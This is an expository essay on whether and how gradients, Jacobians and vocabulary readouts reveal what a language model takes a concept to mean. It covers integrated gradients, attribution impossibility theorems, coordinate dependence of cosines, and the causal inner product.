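# Using Gradients to Find Out What a Language Model Takes a Concept to Mean

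## Gradients, embeddings and the question they are asked to answer

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. The model computes these probabilities using vectors, which are long lists of numbers. The numbers come from training rather than being set by hand, and interpretability researchers try to work out what they represent.

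A gradient measures how fast an output of the model would change if each component of one of its internal vectors moved slightly, so it has as many components as the vector. Training already uses gradients, so they are quick to compute. A gradient might be evidence of meaning. For example, if a nudge to the vector for "bark" makes a model predict "horse" where it used to predict "dog", perhaps the nudge points towards "neigh". Whether that inference is sound depends on what the vectors are and what exactly someone wants to learn from them.

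### From a sentence to a prediction

*Backward Lens* (Katz, Belinkov and colleagues, 2024) uses the example prompt "Lionel Messi plays for". The models it studies are transformers, a type of network that dates from 2017 and underlies nearly all current language models. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose this prompt becomes four tokens, one for each word. The model then looks up each token in a table to get a vector called its input embedding. This vector doesn't depend on the surrounding text, so "plays" has the same input embedding in a sentence about football as in a sentence about a violinist.

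From here on, the model keeps one running vector at each token position, called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far.

Each layer has two stages. The attention stage moves information between positions, for instance from "Messi" to "for". The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then works on each position separately. The vector at one position after a given layer is called an activation. Unlike an input embedding, it includes information from the context, so halfway through the model the activation at "for" may hold a good deal of information about a footballer.

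The residual stream may have hundreds of dimensions in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. Its individual coordinates have no special status because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the whole space, along with every matrix that interacts with it, without changing the model's behavior. Researchers therefore ask what directions in the space mean, since there is little point in asking what a single coordinate means.

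To predict the next token, the model multiplies the final activation at the last position by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The dot product of the activation with a token's row is that token's logit, its score as the next token. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. If the vocabulary held only "Barcelona", "Paris" and "Argentina", with logits 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

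### Gradients and Jacobians

Forget the transformer for a moment and take a function of two numbers:

f = 3x − y

The gradient of f is (3, −1), the rates at which f changes with x and with y. A step of 0.1 in x therefore raises the output by 0.3, and a step of 0.1 in y lowers it by 0.1. For a step in both at once, the change in output is the dot product of the gradient and the step, which multiplies each part of the step by its rate and adds the results. This is exact because f is linear. A transformer is not linear, so its gradients give only approximate changes, for small steps from the vectors it has computed.

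Now add a second output, g = x + 2y, with gradient (1, 2). Stack the two gradients as rows and the result is a Jacobian:

[ 3  −1 ]
[ 1   2 ]

A Jacobian is a matrix containing the rate of change of every output coordinate with respect to every input coordinate. Between two layers of a large model, it has thousands of rows and columns. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, a 2025 paper, uses a modified version called the "detached" Jacobian, which is computed with the input-dependent parts of each operation fixed at their values for one particular text. Fixing those parts makes the map from input embeddings to predicted output linear, and the paper uses this map to decompose a prediction by Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model. The matrix is valid only for the text it was computed on.

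We can find the gradient at an early layer, dozens of layers before the output, by working backward and multiplying by the Jacobian of each step. Suppose that x and y come from two earlier numbers, with x = 2u and y = u + v. The Jacobian of this earlier step has rows (2, 0) and (1, 1). Multiplying (3, −1), the gradient of f with respect to x and y, by this Jacobian gives (5, −1), the gradient of f with respect to u and v. Substitution confirms this, since 3(2u) − (u + v) = 5u − v.

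This is the chain rule, and a backward pass applies it layer after layer. The model first runs forwards on the text. The software then starts from one output number and works back, multiplying at each stage by the Jacobian of the layer it is passing through. This produces a gradient at every layer and every token position, ending at the input embeddings. Katz and colleagues liken the vector at each stage to a hidden state of the backward pass. The gradients from a single pass can be quite different from each other. In the toy example, f has gradient (3, −1) at one level and (5, −1) at the other.

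One backward pass gives the gradient of only one output number, however, and the researcher has to choose which. It might be the logit of "Paris", or the difference between two logits. Often it is the loss, which training tries to reduce and which equals minus the logarithm of the probability of a target token. If the target is "Paris" in the three-token vocabulary above, the gradient of the loss with respect to the three logits is each token's probability, with 1 subtracted for the target: about (0.67, −0.76, 0.09). Katz and colleagues show that one step further back, at the final activation, the gradient is the sum of all the tokens' unembedding vectors weighted by these numbers, if one ignores the model's normalisation steps. The weight for "Paris" is negative because raising its logit lowers the loss, so a researcher who wants the direction towards "Paris" has to flip the gradient's sign.

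If we ignore normalisation, the gradient of a single logit, such as the one for "Paris", with respect to the final activation is that token's row of the unembedding matrix, whatever the sentence. A researcher who decodes this gradient and finds "Paris" has recovered the output they chose to differentiate.

### Two ways to put a vector into words

A gradient with four thousand coordinates can't be read directly, so researchers usually describe it by the tokens whose vectors match it best. This description is called a vocabulary readout. There are two common ways to produce one, and they can give different results.

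One readout finds the nearest input embedding by cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. The similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It does not depend on their lengths.

The other takes the dot product of the vector with each row of the unembedding matrix, as the model does with its own final activation. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, does this with activations. It treats an activation from the middle of the model as if it were the last and lists the tokens the model would then predict. As far as Katz and colleagues could tell, they were the first to apply such a projection to a language model's gradients.

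A token vector's length affects its dot product with another vector, but not its cosine. For example, the dot products of (3, −1) with the token vectors (1, 0) and (2, 2) are 3 and 4, so the longer vector, (2, 2), ranks first. The cosines are about 0.95 and 0.45, so (1, 0) ranks first by cosine.

The more important difference is in what the two tables of vectors represent. An input embedding represents a token that the model has received, and an unembedding row represents a token that it may produce. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a transformer that has no layers, only an embedding followed by an unembedding. Such a model can at best learn which token tends to follow which, for example that "Obama" often follows "Barack". So the input embedding of "Barack" has to score highly against the unembedding row of "Obama". The nearest input embedding to that vector is "Barack" itself,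 while the unembedding matrix ranks "Obama" near the top. Larger models have many layers in between, but the direct path from embedding to unembedding remains, and Elhage and colleagues warn against treating one matrix as the inverse of the other.

Either readout will also return a best match for any vector, even a random one, so it takes further evidence to show that a list of tokens describes a gradient well.

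### Three questions in one

The question "What does the model take this concept to mean?" can stand for at least three different questions, and gradients are more useful for answering some of them than others.

**The dependence question** is which input words the output depends on. To answer it, a researcher computes the gradient at each input embedding and reduces it to one number per token, a word-importance score. If "Messi" gets a high score and "plays" a low one, the prediction is more sensitive to small changes in the embedding of "Messi" than in that of "plays". The scores don't show whether the model treats Messi as a footballer, as an Argentine, or merely as the word that comes after "Lionel".

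**The direction question** is which direction inside the model represents the concept. This concept direction, if it exists, is a direction in activation space along which, for example, texts about football differ from other texts. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay that applies the philosophy of cognitive science to interpretability, uses the example of an image classifier to separate this question from the previous one. Asking which features of an animal the classifier looks for, such as fur or feathers, is different from asking where in the network the information about fur is.

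**The disposition question** is what a concept disposes the model to say, meaning which tokens become more likely, now or later in the text, when an activation is pushed slightly along the concept's direction. Jacobians are a natural tool for this because they measure rates of change. The Jacobian lens, the method of *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, averages Jacobians over many texts to give each token a direction at each layer.

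The answers to these questions can differ. For example, a direction might track whether a text is in French. Pushing along it might raise the logits of "le" and "est" but leave the logit of "French" unchanged. That readout would be a good answer to the disposition question, but it would look like a failure to someone who wanted the concept's name. The word-importance scores for the same text might single out one proper noun that has nothing to do with the language.

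### What it takes to represent something

The answer to the direction question depends on what "represents" means. People in machine learning often call any internal vector a representation, which makes the question trivial. Philosophers of cognitive science require more, and the philosopher Jacqueline Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns their requirements into three criteria that an experimenter can test. She treats the criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation and does not claim that they fully define it.

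- **Information.** The activations carry information about the property in question. To test this, train a probe, a small classifier that tries to predict the property from the activations, and see whether it succeeds on texts it has not met.
- **Use.** The model uses that information to perform its task. The test is an intervention: change the activation so that probes become less certain about the property, leave other properties as they were, and run the rest of the model. If the information was in use, performance should drop.
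- **Misrepresentation.** It must be possible for an activation to get the property wrong. Harding imagines a model that rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because it has classed "waltzes" as a verb. Correct that one classification inside the model, and it should become more willing to accept the sentence.

A gradient provides almost no evidence about Information. In the earlier example, f = 3x − y, if x equals 7 on every input the system ever receives, then x carries no information about anything, but its gradient is still 3. The gradient at an activation describes how the later layers would respond to a change there, while the earlier layers determine how the activation depends on the text. A gradient is also computed on a single text, whereas Harding points out that a single activation carries information only as part of a pattern of activations across many inputs,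 given some way of decoding them.

Gradients can help show how a model uses information, since a gradient estimates how a small intervention would change the output. A probe, by contrast, may find information that the rest of the model ignores. *Use and usability* (2026), a survey of the concept of representation across several disciplines, argues that information in a decodable format may not count as a representation if no other part of the system receives it. A gradient that stays at zero along a direction across many texts would be a reason to suspect that the rest of the model ignores the information there.

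But Harding's test requires more than sensitivity. The intervention has to change one property and leave the others alone, and a step along a gradient doesn't guarantee this. She discusses methods that use gradients to build interventions, although these take the gradient of a probe's error, not of the model's output. She notes that such a step could also disturb other properties, and suggests adding a penalty for every other probe whose predictions shift. Even then, the gradient is used only to choose the alteration, and the evidence for Use comes from running the altered model.

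Similarly, the gradient of the model's output can't establish Misrepresentation by itself, because judging that an activation is wrong requires the right answer, which that gradient does not contain. Given the right answer, an experimenter can use the gradient of a probe's error to find a candidate correction to the activation, but must then test it.

Papers disagree about whether this last criterion belongs on the list. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies all three criteria to a small network that judges whether things are the same, and treats a part that misrepresents two inputs as matching as a natural explanation for a wrong label. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the criterion, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. It also argues that Harding ties representation too closely to particular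 tasks. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) treats the criterion as redundant for its own purposes. The disagreement matters little for gradients, because the strongest case for them rests on Use.

A defender of gradients might argue that use is all there is to meaning. Some philosophers hold a similar view, conceptual role semantics, on which the content of a representation depends on its functional role within the system. Harding reports that several researchers have proposed it as an account of meaning in language models. If they are right, a gradient measures a small part of meaning. A functional role includes a state's causes as well as its effects, across all the texts in which the state occurs, while a gradient covers only the effects of small changes around one text. Harding adds that if the property at issue belongs to the world and not just to the text, roles inside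 the model are not enough, and the account needs either a separate theory of reference or roles that extend beyond the model.

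## What the mathematics allows a gradient to say about meaning

Even a small part of a concept's role could be worth measuring, provided the measurement is sound and nobody overinterprets it.

### The case for gradients

Let x be an embedding or activation, f one output of the model, and d a small change in x. If g is the gradient of f at x, then

f(x + d) ≈ f(x) + g · d

This is the first-order approximation, and its error shrinks faster than the step. Take f = x² at x = 3, where the gradient is 6. For a step of 0.1, the predicted rise is 0.6 and the true rise is 0.61. For a step of 0.05, the predicted rise is 0.3 and the true rise is 0.3025, so halving the step cuts the error to a quarter. The gradient gives the best linear prediction of what a small change does, because no other linear rule has an error that shrinks faster than the step.

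The prediction is also causal. Unlike a probe, a gradient comes from the model's own computation. It gives the rate at which the output would change if this vector changed and every other input to the later layers stayed the same.

Computing a gradient takes one text and a choice of output, with no labelled data. To train a probe for a concept, someone must first sort many texts by whether they involve the concept, which builds that person's idea of the concept into the probe.

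Now add the premise that a concept's meaning for a model lies, at least partly, in its effects on what the model goes on to say. If nudging "bark" towards "neigh" raises the logit of "horse" and lowers the logit of "dog", those two rates are then part of what "bark" means to the model, and not merely a symptom of it. The argument runs:

1. The gradient at a vector gives the effects of small changes in that vector on the chosen output.
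2. Part of what a concept means to a model consists in such effects.
3. Therefore, the gradient measures part of what the concept means to the model.

Step 1 is a theorem of calculus, and anyone with some sympathy for conceptual role semantics will grant step 2. Errors arise when people conclude more from the gradient than step 1 justifies, for example by taking a gradient of zero to mean that the input made no difference, or by treating the gradient as a direction with a meaning of its own.

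### Saturation and integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example of how a zero can mislead:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

The function f(x) equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 after that. At x = 2 the function has saturated, so its gradient is 0, even though x is its only input and raising x from 0 to 2 increased f by 1.

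Language models also have nearly flat regions, including one at the output. The slope of a token's probability p with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.001 at p = 0.999. So when a text leaves almost no doubt about the next word, the backward pass starts from a tiny number, and the words that removed the doubt can get tiny gradients.

The repair is to add up gradients along a path. Choose a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of any signal, and move in a straight line from x′ to the actual input x. After a fraction α of the way, the position is x′ + α(x − x′). By the chain rule, the output F changes with α at the rate

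Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ

with each partial derivative taken at the current position. Integrate this rate from α = 0 to α = 1. The total has to be F(x) − F(x′), since that is how much the output changed along the way. It also splits into one term for each coordinate, and these terms are the integrated gradients:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ dα

Each attribution is the change in a coordinate multiplied by the average gradient along the path. In the saturated example with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half. The average is ½, and ½ × 2 = 1, which is how much f rose.

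This property, that the terms add up to F(x) − F(x′), is called completeness. For text, a researcher adds the terms for all the coordinates of a token's embedding to get its word-importance score. Sundararajan and colleagues approximate the integral by averaging over points on the line, usually 20 to 300, though their translation model needed 100 to 1,000. When they applied the method to a network that classifies questions by the type of answer required, "how many" pushed the prediction towards a number, and the name "charles" pushed it towards a yes or no. These findings are useful for understanding a classifier, but they answer only the dependence question.

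An integrated gradient depends heavily on the baseline. In the saturated example, the integrated gradient at x = 2 is 0 with a baseline of 1, and 2 with a baseline of −1. Both values are correct, because an integrated gradient describes a pair of inputs. For images, Sundararajan and colleagues use a black picture as the baseline. For text they use the all-zero embedding, though they concede that it isn't a valid input. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings close to zero, so zero can stand for a word with no importance. But no text produces the zero embedding, or most of the points between it and a real token's embedding, so the average includes gradients at inputs the model never receives in use.

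What a zero baseline represents depends on how the inputs are encoded. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two image classifiers, one taking pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0, with weights that make their outputs identical. Their plain gradients agree, but their integrated gradients from a zero baseline differ. The same kind of shift is possible in a language model that adds a learned position vector to each token's embedding. If we add a vector c to every token's embedding, subtract c from every position vector, and leave the unembedding matrix unchanged, the sums stay the same and so does the model's behavior. But a zero token embedding now has the effect that an embedding of −c had before.

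### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Completeness sounds like an obvious virtue. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) claims that it "grounds the meaning of the magnitude and sign of attributions". Unfortunately, the sign may not mean what readers expect it to mean. Consider these two functions:

a(x) = |x − 1|
b(x) = 2 − |x − 1|

Both a and b equal 1 at x = 0 and at x = 2, so by completeness both have an integrated gradient of 0 at x = 2 with baseline 0. But their plain gradients at x = 2 are 1 for a and −1 for b, so a small increase in x raises a and lowers b.

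Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this problem is general. Their main theorem covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients qualify. So does SHAP, a popular method that averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features. The theorem needs two assumptions:

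- **The baseline reaches outside the region of interest.** The user wants to know how the model behaves when a feature moves within some distance of its present value, and the baseline puts some weight on values further away.
- **The class of possible models is rich enough.** Whatever the behavior inside the region, the class contains models that match it there and continue outside it as any continuous function made of two linear pieces. Large enough networks built from the max(0, x) operation satisfy this when the behavior inside the region is piecewise linear too.

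Suppose a user wants to tell two behaviors apart, such as rising and falling, from the attribution alone. A test's specificity is the probability that it accepts the first behavior when the first is true, and its sensitivity is the probability that it detects the second when the second is true. Bilodeau and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, the worst-case specificity and sensitivity over all models in the class add up to at most 1, which is no better than a coin flip.

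The proof generalises the example of a and b. For any behavior inside the region and any attribution value, there is a model with both, because the function can be changed outside the region until the sum equals that value. A model that rises inside the region can therefore have the same attribution as one that falls there, so no test that uses only the attribution can tell them apart.

Bilodeau and colleagues give two pieces of evidence that this failure also occurs outside the worst case, which matters because nobody chose a language model's weights to make attribution fail. They first consider a simple family of models, axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a normal distribution, and show that for suitable baselines any complete and linear method gets the sign of the slope wrong more than a quarter of the time. They then train networks on five tabular and three image datasets and use SHAP and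 integrated gradients to judge whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output is sensitive to the feature at all. Both methods come out close to random guessing on almost every task. None of these networks was a language model, and results for pixels may not carry over to words, so the experiments give a reason to test word-importance scores but do not settle how they perform.

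The theorem doesn't apply to the plain gradient, because the gradient is not complete. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can perfectly separate sensitive from insensitive models if the changes to the features are small enough. In their experiments, which changed features by up to a tenth of their range, the gradient did much better than chance on some tabular datasets but no better than chance on images. They recommend deciding exactly what to find out, then running the model on many altered inputs. For ten features of a suitably smooth model, they estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect a small sensitivity more than 90 percent of the time. In the worst case, the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, which is discouraging for an embedding with thousands of coordinates.

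Integrated gradients address saturation, where a word can contribute to the output and still have a plain gradient of zero. They account for the whole difference in output between an input and a baseline, but they lose the plain gradient's guarantee about small changes. The model may therefore still be sensitive to a word whose integrated gradient is zero.

### Which output to differentiate

Another difficulty concerns the output being differentiated, since logits can change without changing the probabilities. If the earlier logits for "Barcelona", "Paris" and "Argentina" rise from 2, 1 and 0 to 7, 6 and 5, the probabilities stay the same because a common factor of e⁵ cancels in the softmax.

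The amount added can itself depend on the input, as Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out. Let s(x) be any differentiable function of the input, and add it to every logit:

new logitᵢ(x) = logitᵢ(x) + s(x)

Adding any differentiable function s of the input to all the logits leaves every probability unchanged, but it adds the gradient of s to each logit's gradient. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that individual logits and their gradients "are meaningless on their own".

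We can build such a model from an ordinary transformer by adding a fixed vector c to every row of the unembedding matrix. If h is the final activation, every logit rises by h · c, so the output probabilities stay the same. Ignoring normalisation, the gradient of the "Paris" logit with respect to h changes from the "Paris" row to the "Paris" row plus c. If c is a hundred times the original "Argentina" row, the new gradient points almost exactly in the direction of that row, even though the model's output probabilities haven't changed.

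*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) carries out a version of this on an image classifier. In the original network, heatmaps for a photograph of a football match were meant to show where the ball was. After the alteration, the heatmap computed from the logits highlighted the upper left corner of the picture instead, while the heatmap computed from the probabilities did not change.

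The problem does not affect any output that depends only on the probabilities, such as a token's probability, the logarithm of that probability, or the loss. The difference between two logits also qualifies, because it equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. In the example above, subtracting the "Paris" row from the "Barcelona" row cancels c.

The logit difference also avoids one source of saturation. When the model is almost certain of a token, the gradients of that token's probability and log-probability approach zero. The difference between its logit and another token's does not flatten in this way at the softmax, though earlier layers may still saturate. But someone has to choose the other token, and comparing "Paris" with "London" will usually give a different gradient from comparing "Paris" with "the".

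Nobody adds arbitrary functions to the logits of a working model, but the problem can still affect the gradient of a single logit, because the usual training loss depends only on the probabilities and so is the same for every s(x). Srinivas and Fleuret are puzzled that logit gradients in standard image classifiers look as sensible as they do. They suggest reading a logit as the logarithm of an unnormalised probability density over inputs, so that its gradient points towards inputs more typical of the class. In their experiments on image classifiers, making this implicit density fit the real data better improved the gradients, and making it fit worse harmed them. If they are right, the gradient of the "Paris" logit may reflect which contexts go with "Paris", which is different from what the model's choice of "Paris" over other tokens depends on.

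Some evidence favors logits. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) finds that the results of gradient methods for images differ considerably between logits and probabilities, and that the methods locate the relevant part of the picture better with logits. So the shift argument shows what could go wrong with a logit gradient, but not that it usually does. Still, using a logit difference takes only one subtraction and avoids this problem, so a paper that differentiates a single logit should explain why.

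Probabilities do not completely determine the gradient. Srinivas and Fleuret show that two models can have nearly equal losses but very different loss gradients. For example, the functions x and x + 0.001 sin(10,000x) never differ by more than 0.001, but the slope of the first is always 1, while the slope of the second varies between −9 and 11.

For language models the gap is wider, because their inputs are discrete. The embedding table holds a finite number of vectors, and no text can give the model an input between them. Two models could assign identical probabilities after every possible text and still have different gradients at every input embedding, because the gradient depends on how the model responds to vectors between those embeddings. Trained networks may be smooth enough for this not to matter, but the mathematics doesn't guarantee it.

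### A gradient is not an embedding

Suppose we have chosen a sensible output and the function is well behaved. The gradient has the same number of components as an embedding, so it is tempting to look for the embedding it most resembles.

The earlier function f = 3x − y has gradient g = (3, −1). Two candidate directions are u = (1, 0) and v = (0, −1), which might point from the current embedding towards two other tokens. The cosine of g with u is 0.95 and with v is 0.32, so a vocabulary readout by cosine selects u.

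If we stretch the first axis tenfold, so that the new coordinate is X = 10x, and the next layer divides by ten to compensate, the function becomes f = 0.3X − y. Its output is the same as before for every input. The direction u becomes (10, 0), v is still (0, −1), and the gradient becomes (0.3, −1).

| | Before stretching | After stretching |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (3, −1) | (0.3, −1) |
| Cosine with u | 0.95 | 0.29 |
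| Cosine with v | 0.32 | 0.96 |
| Dot product with u | 3 | 3 |
| Dot product with v | 1 | 1 |

The readout by cosine now picks v. Nothing about the model's behavior has changed.

This is because stretching an axis makes displacements along it longer and gradients along it smaller. For example, if a heating bill falls by 9 euros for each degree Celsius, it falls by 5 euros for each degree Fahrenheit. A change of 5 degrees Celsius is a change of 9 degrees Fahrenheit, so the saving is 45 euros on either scale. We can multiply a rate by a change, but it makes little sense to ask whether the two are similar. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) uses the same two scales to explain why integrated gradients don't depend on the choice of units. The method multiplies each gradient by a displacement, so the two effects cancel, provided the baseline is also converted to the new scale.

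*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) gives the general rule for how the weights of a linear probe change with the coordinates, and the same rule applies to gradients. If an invertible matrix A changes the coordinates, a displacement d becomes Ad, while a vector w that reads a number off a displacement becomes (A⁻¹)ᵀw. The paper proves that in two or more dimensions, no rule for turning readout vectors into displacements is consistent under every such A, except the useless rule that turns everything into zero. Converting between the two kinds of vector requires an inner product, which fixes lengths and angles.

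Even the direction of steepest ascent depends on how we measure length, because finding it means comparing steps of equal length. In the original coordinates, the steepest step is proportional to (3, −1). In the stretched coordinates, it is proportional to (0.3, −1), which converts back to (0.03, −1), a quite different direction.

Sundararajan and colleagues point out that gradients depend only on the function a network computes and not on its implementation. This is true when the inputs come in fixed units, as pixels do, but it does not extend to a language model's embeddings. The model's inputs are tokens, and training chooses the embedding table along with all the other weights, so a gradient at an input embedding is a gradient at an internal vector.

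### The reply from normalisation

A good reply to this argument is that a real transformer can't absorb the stretch. Most current models apply a step called RMSNorm before each attention or MLP stage. It divides the activation by the root mean square of its coordinates, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number called a gain. Stretching one axis of the residual stream changes the root mean square by an amount that varies from text to text, so no fixed change to the next layer's weights can undo it.

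A rotation, by contrast, does not change a vector's root mean square. *QuaRot* (2024), a method for running language models at low numerical precision, relies on this. Once it has moved the gains into the neighbouring weight matrices, it can rotate the residual stream freely. Because (Q⁻¹)ᵀ = Q for a rotation matrix Q, gradients and displacements rotate in the same way, and the cosines between them stay the same.

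How freely one can change coordinates depends on the type of normalisation. An older version, LayerNorm, also subtracts the average of the coordinates, which gives special status to the direction in which all coordinates are equal. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that one must rewrite such a model in RMSNorm form before rotating it freely. Leaving the gains where they are restricts the allowed changes further. Sweeney (2026) proves in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* that the only rotations and reflections then allowed in a typical RMSNorm model are reorderings and sign flips of the coordinates. LayerNorm allows only reorderings and flipping all the signs together. When he applied allowed changes to seven models, including Llama and Qwen models, their outputs moved by about a ten-thousandth at most. Flipping signs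 independently is not allowed in GPT-2, because it uses LayerNorm, and doing so moved the output by more than 100.

All of these changes preserve cosines. The tenfold stretch is therefore ruled out in the residual stream, and the cosine between a gradient and an embedding there is a real property of the model.

The objection still applies elsewhere in the network. Attention takes dot products between vectors called queries and keys, so one can stretch every query along some axis and shrink every key along it by the same factor without changing the result. Yao and colleagues show that cosines among queries or among keys depend on this arbitrary choice, even in models whose position encoding restricts which stretches are possible.

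The ambiguity also exists between the last RMSNorm and the unembedding matrix, where it matters more for vocabulary readouts. If we multiply the norm's gain on the first coordinate by ten and divide the first column of the unembedding matrix by ten, every logit stays the same, but the cosines between unembedding rows and other vectors can change, as in the table above. This assumes that the model has separate embedding and unembedding matrices. A researcher can remove the ambiguity by multiplying the gains into the unembedding matrix before decoding.

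The reply shows that the ordinary cosine is well defined in the residual stream, but it leaves open whether that cosine is the right measure of resemblance. Rotations also preserve other measures of angle. For instance, one could rescale the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, and then compute cosines. If someone rotates the model, this rescaling rotates with it and the cosines stay the same. The ordinary cosine treats a step of length 1 the same in every direction, but if activations vary a hundred times more along one direction than another, such a step may be routine along the first and extremely rare along the second.

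A dot product with a specific displacement avoids these problems because it is the same in any coordinates. For example, the dot product of the gradient at the embedding of "bark" with the embedding of "neigh" minus the embedding of "bark" is the first-order prediction of how the output changes when "neigh" replaces "bark". But replacing a word is not a small change, and only experiments can show how large the error is.

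### The causal inner product

A researcher who wants to get a direction from a gradient, and not just a prediction, has to choose an inner product. In 2024 Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch proposed one for the final layer, where the model computes its logits. If λ is the final activation on some text and γ is the unembedding row of some token, then the token's logit is λ · γ. Activations and unembedding rows are different kinds of vector, and a gradient is the same kind as an unembedding row.

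*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out how much freedom there is. Take any invertible matrix A and any fixed vector γ₀, and make two replacements:

γ becomes A(γ − γ₀)
λ becomes (A⁻¹)ᵀλ

The matrices cancel in the dot product, and the new logit is λ · γ − λ · γ₀. The second term is another softmax shift, the same for every token, so the softmax removes it. The probabilities are therefore the same for every choice of A, and we cannot use them to determine which A gives the right angles.

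Park, Choe and Veitch choose an inner product, which they call the causal inner product, that makes the directions of causally separable concepts perpendicular. Two concepts are causally separable if one can vary either without the other, as with the language of a word and the gender of the person it describes. They estimate this inner product from C, the covariance matrix of the unembedding rows, which records how much the rows vary in each direction. Multiplying the rows by the inverse square root of C, known as whitening, makes them spread out equally in all directions. Gradients and activations can then be represented in the same space and compared by ordinary cosine. Multiplying a gradient by C⁻¹ turns it into a step for the activation. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theoretical work on language models, credits the proposal with unifying probing and steering, which adds concept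 directions to activations.

Multiplying the gradient by C⁻¹ solves the stretching problem. Suppose that in the original coordinates the unembedding rows vary equally along both axes, so that C⁻¹ changes nothing and the gradient (3, −1) gives the step (3, −1). Stretching the first axis of the activations by a factor of 10 divides the first coordinate of every unembedding row by 10 and its variance by 100. C⁻¹ now multiplies the first coordinate by 100, so the stretched gradient (0.3, −1) becomes the step (30, −1), which is (3, −1) in the original coordinates.

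An inner product must be consistent across coordinate systems, but a great many are, so consistency alone doesn't show that the angles are meaningful. Golechha and colleagues, as reported by Yao and colleagues, argue that nearly perpendicular directions can arise generically in high-dimensional spaces, and that whitening can itself produce them. If so, finding that separable concepts are nearly perpendicular is weak evidence that the inner product reflects anything the model learned.

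*The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) argues that two activations are close if they lead the model to similar probabilities. It calls the common practice of adding a probe's weights to an activation a "type mismatch", because the weights are a readout vector and changing an activation requires a displacement. The same objection applies to adding a raw gradient to an activation.

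Their alternative, dual steering, averages the unembedding rows, weighted by the probabilities the model currently assigns. It adds the probe's weights to this average, then looks for the activation that would produce the new average. For a small step, this again amounts to multiplying the probe's weights by C⁻¹, but the covariance now uses the model's current probabilities, so it changes from one text to the next.

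Park and colleagues prove that, among all activations with a given score on the probe, dual steering finds the one whose output distribution is closest to the original in Kullback–Leibler divergence. They also tested it on Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, by trying to change the verb that follows "what it costs US taxpayers to build and" to its third-person form. Adding the probe's weights directly put a good deal of probability on the irrelevant word "to" along the way. Dual steering moved probability from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates".

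Both proposals apply directly only to vectors that feed straight into a softmax. An input embedding or an activation halfway through the model has many layers between it and the output, so the unembedding rows do not supply an inner product there. Anyone who reads a gradient as a direction at those points still relies on an inner product, usually the ordinary one, and needs some evidence that it is a good choice.

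## Why the choice of layer and token changes the gradient

The gradient also depends on the layers between the vector and the output. For the same text and output, the gradients at an input embedding and at an activation halfway through the model can point in quite different directions, and both can be correct.

### From a later layer to an earlier one

Let a be an activation at an early layer, b the activation at a later layer, and J the Jacobian of b with respect to a. If we write gradients as columns, the chain rule gives

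gradient at a = Jᵀ × gradient at b

where ᵀ means that the rows and columns of J change places. Each layer adds its result to the residual stream, so its Jacobian is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector as it is, plus the Jacobian of whatever the layer added. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) writes out the second part for an attention stage as a product of normalisation and attention terms.

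If a layer adds little, the gradients just above and just below it are nearly the same, but small differences compound over many layers. Suppose each of thirty layers stretches one direction by 10% and shrinks another by 10%. A gradient of (1, 1) at the top then becomes about (17, 0.04) at the bottom. A vocabulary readout would reflect both directions equally at the top but almost only the first at the bottom.

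The two gradients still give the same predictions. A small step d in a, at the early layer, becomes the step Jd in b, at the later layer, and the dot product of d with the gradient at a equals the dot product of Jd with the gradient at b. The gradient at b gives the effect of changing b while everything the model computed earlier stays the same. The gradient at a gives the effect of changing a and letting the layers in between respond. If a small change to a along some direction has no effect on b, the gradient at a is zero along that direction. The gradient at b may be large along a direction in which no small change to a could move b.

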